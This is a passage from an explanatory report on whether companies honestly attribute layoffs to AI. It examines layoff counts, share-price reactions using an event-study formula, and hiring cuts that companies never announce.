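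False claims raise the total number of layoffs blamed on AI and silence lowers it, so a total can be about right even when many of the reasons behind it are wrong. Suppose 100 companies of the same size lay off the same number of people, and AI has taken over the work at 10 of them. Five of those 10 don't mention AI, and 5 of the other 90 blame it falsely. Ten companies then name AI, which matches the true number, but half of them are wrong. If 18 of the other 90 blame AI falsely, 23 companies name it and only 5 are right. Nobody has measured either error, so neither the 208,000 nor Challenger's total is a reliable maximum or minimum.

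Executives' comments about AI on earnings calls seem to be a poor guide to their companies' productivity. Ma and colleagues measured the tone of AI discussions in about 10,000 earnings-call transcripts. Managers were consistently optimistic, but their optimism had no significant relationship with productivity.

### Share prices after AI-linked layoffs

If companies cite AI because investors like to hear it, their share prices should rise, but many have fallen. In May 2026 the business broadcaster CNBC listed 23 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, that had tied layoffs to AI. By May 15, 13 of them were trading below their announcement-day price, down about 25% on average, according to Market Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026). Market Briefs concluded that the reaction to layoffs had "flipped" once companies began to blame AI.

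The list doesn't support that conclusion. The 25% figure leaves out the ten companies whose shares had not fallen. If those ten had gained 20% on average, the 23 companies together would be down only about 5% on average. And if each share were as likely to end up lower as higher, at least 13 of 23 would be lower about one time in three.

The periods also differ, from about four months for Nike to eight for the software company Salesforce, and many other things happened during them. Nike's shares fell about 35% after it cut nearly 800 distribution workers and cited automation, but a layoff that small probably had little to do with the fall. Market Briefs itself mentions tariffs, the costs of the Iran war and the end of pandemic overhiring as other burdens on these companies. One of its examples, the freelance marketplace Fiverr, is not in the S&P 500.

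Financial economists use an event study to isolate investors' response to a piece of news. They take the share's return over a short window around the announcement, often a day or two, and subtract the return they would have expected given what the market did:

abnormal return = R − (α + β·M)

R is the share's return and M is the market's. Economists estimate α and β from earlier months, and β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market. If a company's shares have an α of zero and a β of 1.2, and the market falls 2% on the day the company announces layoffs, the shares would be expected to fall 2.4%. If they fall 3%, the abnormal return is −0.6%. Averaging over many announcements removes much of the effect of unrelated company news. It doesn't remove the effect of news that regularly arrives with layoffs, such as disappointing quarterly results, so a careful study excludes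 days with such news.

Ma and colleagues collected hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years. The average share-price response to the AI layoffs was close to zero, though shares in the payments company Block jumped. Ma's article for general readers doesn't give the number of layoff announcements or the period over which the study measured share prices, so it is hard to judge how large an effect the study could have missed.

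Blaming layoffs on AI can help a company's share price even if the average reaction is zero, because investors might have reacted worse to another explanation for the same layoffs. If the price would fall 3% when the company blames weak sales and stay unchanged when it blames AI, naming AI preserves 3% of the company's value. A Goldman Sachs analysis, summarized in Particle News' *goldman sachs finds ai layoff announcements now drive stock declines*, weakly suggests such an effect. Shares fell about 2% on average after layoffs that companies presented as automation or restructuring, and they fell further when companies used the word "restructuring." But companies that restructure may already be in worse trouble, and a news aggregator's summary is thin evidence.

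Goldman also found that the companies announcing cuts had weaker profit growth and faster growth in debt and interest costs than their industry peers. This counts against Cappelli's remark that the companies laying people off are not struggling. It also suggests that ordinary cost-cutting is a likely motive for many of the layoffs that companies attribute to automation.

A flat share price also would not prove that a company had lied about AI, because investors may have already expected the layoffs. Daniel Keum, a management professor at Columbia Business School, adds that if every company in an industry uses AI to cut costs, competition can cancel the gain. AI could then replace many workers without making any one company more valuable than its rivals.

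### Hires that no company announces

All of this evidence concerns layoffs, but the payroll studies found that junior employment fell mainly because companies hired fewer people. Companies don't announce the graduates they decide not to recruit, and the Goldman total leaves out hiring freezes, jobs that managers never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. A company that hires 500 graduates and dismisses them a year later adds 500 to the total, but cancelling the intake would have added nothing. Challenger does count announced hiring plans, which were up 36% for the year through November 2026, but these cover only the people employers intend to recruit.

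Share prices are of little use as evidence about a canceled intake either, because investors usually learn of it only through lower costs in later results. With no announcement to explain, the company has little occasion to exaggerate or hide AI's role. AI washing could still distort survey evidence on junior hiring. An executive who has spent a year telling investors that AI is making the company leaner may give a pollster the same reason for hiring fewer graduates, and may believe it by then.
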